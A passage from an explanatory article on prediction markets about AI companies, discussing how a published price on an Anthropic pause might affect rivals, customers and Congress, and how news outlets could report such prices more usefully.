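It is also unclear whether a published price would make AI companies more or less cautious. A rival that saw a 40% chance of an Anthropic pause might feel able to slow down, or might rush out a model to win Anthropic's customers. Its sales staff could quote the figure to a customer deciding whether to sign a year-long contract. In Congress, opponents of regulation could cite the price as proof that companies would stop voluntarily, and supporters could cite it as proof that the danger was real. No one has documented any of these responses to a prediction market on AI. Smart and colleagues say that even for elections, where researchers have worried about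 this for longer, the effect of market prices on political results is unresolved.

News outlets could make a misleading price less harmful by printing the settlement rule and the cost of moving the price by five points. The total amount traded is less helpful than it looks, since Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warnings. In the January leaderboard market, about a quarter of the $29 million traded was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that didn't win. For a question such as the Anthropic pause, readers would also learn more from seeing prices for several deadlines side by side. If a pause by the end of October cost 40 cents and one by the end of December cost 65, readers could see that traders gave a 25% chance to a pause beginning in November or December.
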